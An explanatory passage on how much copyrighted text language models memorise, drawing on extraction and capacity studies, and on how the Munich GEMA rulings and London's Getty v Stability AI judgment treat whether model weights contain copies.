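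### How much of a book comes back

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%.

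That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because reaching 0.1% over 50 tokens takes an average probability of about 87% per token. In a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1, none of roughly 62,000 passages reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could repeat text from only four small areas of the book, which contained famous quotations, for instance from the King James Bible. Chance therefore doesn't explain the extractable passages, although some may come from other texts that quote the same words.

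The table shows the share of each of two novels that lay within passages whose probability exceeded each of three thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
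| Llama 1, 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1, 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These figures alone don't show that anyone could extract the whole book, because the test supplies 50 correct tokens before every passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave the larger Llama 3.1 model only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and always took its most probable continuations. It produced almost the entire book nearly word for word, so Chiang's claim is wrong for this book.

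In both Llama models, most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text in extractable passages. Llama 3.1 could repeat only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the pirated collection that supplied the books. Half of the 200 books were chosen deliberately and included popular titles, so the sample probably overstates how common heavy memorisation is.

Repetition is the most likely reason for the difference between the two novels. The web is full of quotations from *Harry Potter*, so many of its sentences probably appeared repeatedly in the training data. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 1 is almost as large as the later model but could reproduce far less of the same book. Meta trained the later model on about ten times as much text, which may have included more copies of the book. Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why models memorise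 some texts and not others.

Moderate differences in the probability a model gives each correct token become large differences in its chance of reproducing a long passage, because the probabilities multiply. At 60% per token, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage is about one in 120 billion, which makes the passage practically impossible to extract. At 90% the chance is about one in 200, and at 99% it is about 60%. A text can therefore seem to be either present or absent when the model has learned it to some degree.

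### How many texts could fit

The amount any model can memorise is also limited. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training models on random data. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount it memorises is the number of bits by which it shortens the data's description. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

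Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per weight, derived from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers trained on random labels. The figure evidently depends on the type of data and the training method.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 could hold about 250 billion bits. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens. If each token carries 3 bits that grammar and context don't already make predictable, storing all the training text word for word would take 45 trillion bits, about 180 times the model's capacity. *Harry Potter*, at roughly 100,000 tokens, would take 300,000 bits, or little more than a millionth of the capacity. The model therefore has room for many whole books, but only for a small fraction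 of its training text. The 3 bits per token are a guess, and the 3.6 bits per weight come from Morris and colleagues, whose largest trained model had only 1.5 billion weights, but even an error by a factor of ten wouldn't change this conclusion.

Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise, after which they memorise less of individual texts. This fits the low average for Books3. A model therefore doesn't store copies of most of the books it was trained on, and it can't store a copy of its whole training set. It is fair to say that Llama 3.1 has learned only patterns from *Sandman Slim*. For *Harry Potter*, though, the "pattern" is so specific that it determines nearly every next word, so it contains as much information as the text.

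The comparison of a model to a JPEG also needs correcting, because a JPEG loses detail across the whole picture, while Llama 3.1 has retained almost all of one novel and almost nothing of another.

### Is the book in the weights?

A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that a memorised work must be in the model's weights. A user can type a few words and get back a long passage from the training data. The passage was not in the prompt, and a model running without web access has no source other than its weights. "There is nowhere else it could be", they write, in a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote.

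The best reply to the claim that a model contains its training texts starts from the fact that a language model gives every possible text some probability, including novels that nobody has written yet. If being able to output a text were enough to contain it, every model would contain every book. The weights also produce nothing without a prompt and a rule for choosing tokens. No group of weights corresponds to a particular chapter of a book, as a section of a text file does, and the same weights help predict countless other texts. On this view, the weights are a set of learned tendencies, and the text comes into existence only when someone runs the model.

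The first point loses its force once one counts bits. A continuation with a probability of one in a quadrillion lacks about 50 bits, which a user would have to supply through repeated attempts or a more detailed prompt, while a continuation with a probability of 50% lacks only one. The opening words of *Harry Potter* contain a tiny fraction of the book's information, so nearly all the rest has to come from the weights. Needing a prompt and a rule also doesn't distinguish a model from a music file, since a program has to decode an MP3 before it can be played.

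Weights can hold a text even though no group of them is reserved for any one chapter. The entries in an associative memory likewise share one matrix.

For heavily memorised books, Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore have the better argument about what information a model contains. The reply to them remains strong when the prompt supplies much of the text or the output appears once in thousands of attempts. A court could still decide that information in this form is not a "copy", because "copy" is a legal term.

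### Munich and London

Two courts ruled on the matter within a week of each other in November 2025, and at first sight they gave opposite answers.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", without web search, and received recognisable though partly altered versions of the lyrics. They put some of the questions to customised chatbots whose instructions described them as experts on song lyrics.

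OpenAI replied that users can provoke such outputs. It demonstrated this with a puzzle of 13 questions whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the puzzle supported GEMA's case, because its questions determined each word, whereas GEMA's simple questions gave little more than a title.

The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), holds that the lyrics are reproducibly fixed in the models' weights and that this is a reproduction under German copyright law. That law, like the EU directive behind it, covers reproduction in any form, including one that people can perceive only with a device. The weights can hold a copy even though they express the lyrics as probabilities, just as an MP3 file is a copy even though it discards part of the music. GEMA did not have to point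 to a separate record for each song, because some JPEG files also scatter an image's information throughout the file. The exception for text and data mining does not cover such copies in the model.

Chiang compared a model to a JPEG to explain why it doesn't contain exact text. The Munich judges later used the same comparison to support their view that a model can still contain a copy, because the law doesn't require a copy to be exact or stored in one place.

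A week earlier, on 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion at the High Court in London. According to the judgment, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the model's weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" and do not store an infringing copy.

That finding is weaker evidence about memorisation than it sounds, because Getty never claimed that the model stored its pictures. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Getty had dropped two claims by the end of the trial. It dropped the one about training because the evidence suggested that training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom, and the one about the model's outputs after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts. Its remaining claim relied on a rule against importing an "infringing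 copy". According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making its weights would have been an infringement. The judge rejected this reading, holding that something which has never stored a copy can't be an infringing copy.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Text (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) | Images (Stable Diffusion) |
| Did the claimant say the model stores the works? | Yes | No |
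| Outputs at issue in the copyright ruling | Recognisable lyrics from simple prompts | None, after Getty withdrew the claim |
| Legal question | Is memorisation a reproduction? | Is the model an imported infringing copy? |

The Munich court applied its reasoning again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, Suno argued that its model contained only "mathematically learned patterns and generalized features". GEMA had entered the original lyrics, title and style of six songs without specifying melody, harmony or rhythm, and the court recognised original elements of the songs in Suno's output. Lyrics constrain the rhythm of a tune, so these prompts provided more information about the music than a title alone would, but they don't determine a melody.

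The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says that the Suno ruling directly contradicts the London one. The wording does conflict, but the Munich judges could compare outputs with the originals, whereas the claimant in London accepted that the model stored nothing. A British court with evidence like Cooper's might find that a particular model stores a particular book.

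Neither of the 2025 rulings is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the case as under appeal in August 2026. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge's view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. The Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, and a key question will be whether an infringing copy has to contain an actual copy.

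The answers affect damages and also what counts as distribution. If a model is a copy of a book, a company that publishes the model's weights also distributes the book. Cooper and colleagues note that courts could order such a model destroyed, as they have done with pirated DVDs. Memorisation also varies between books, which makes it harder for authors to sue as a group, because evidence that a model memorised *Harry Potter* does not show that it memorised *Sandman Slim*.

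The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. If a model stored each text separately, as a library does, OpenAI could comply by removing the nine lyrics. But if the lyrics are scattered across weights also used for other texts, as in the court's comparison with a JPEG, removing them may mean changing weights that those texts depend on or retraining the model without the lyrics.
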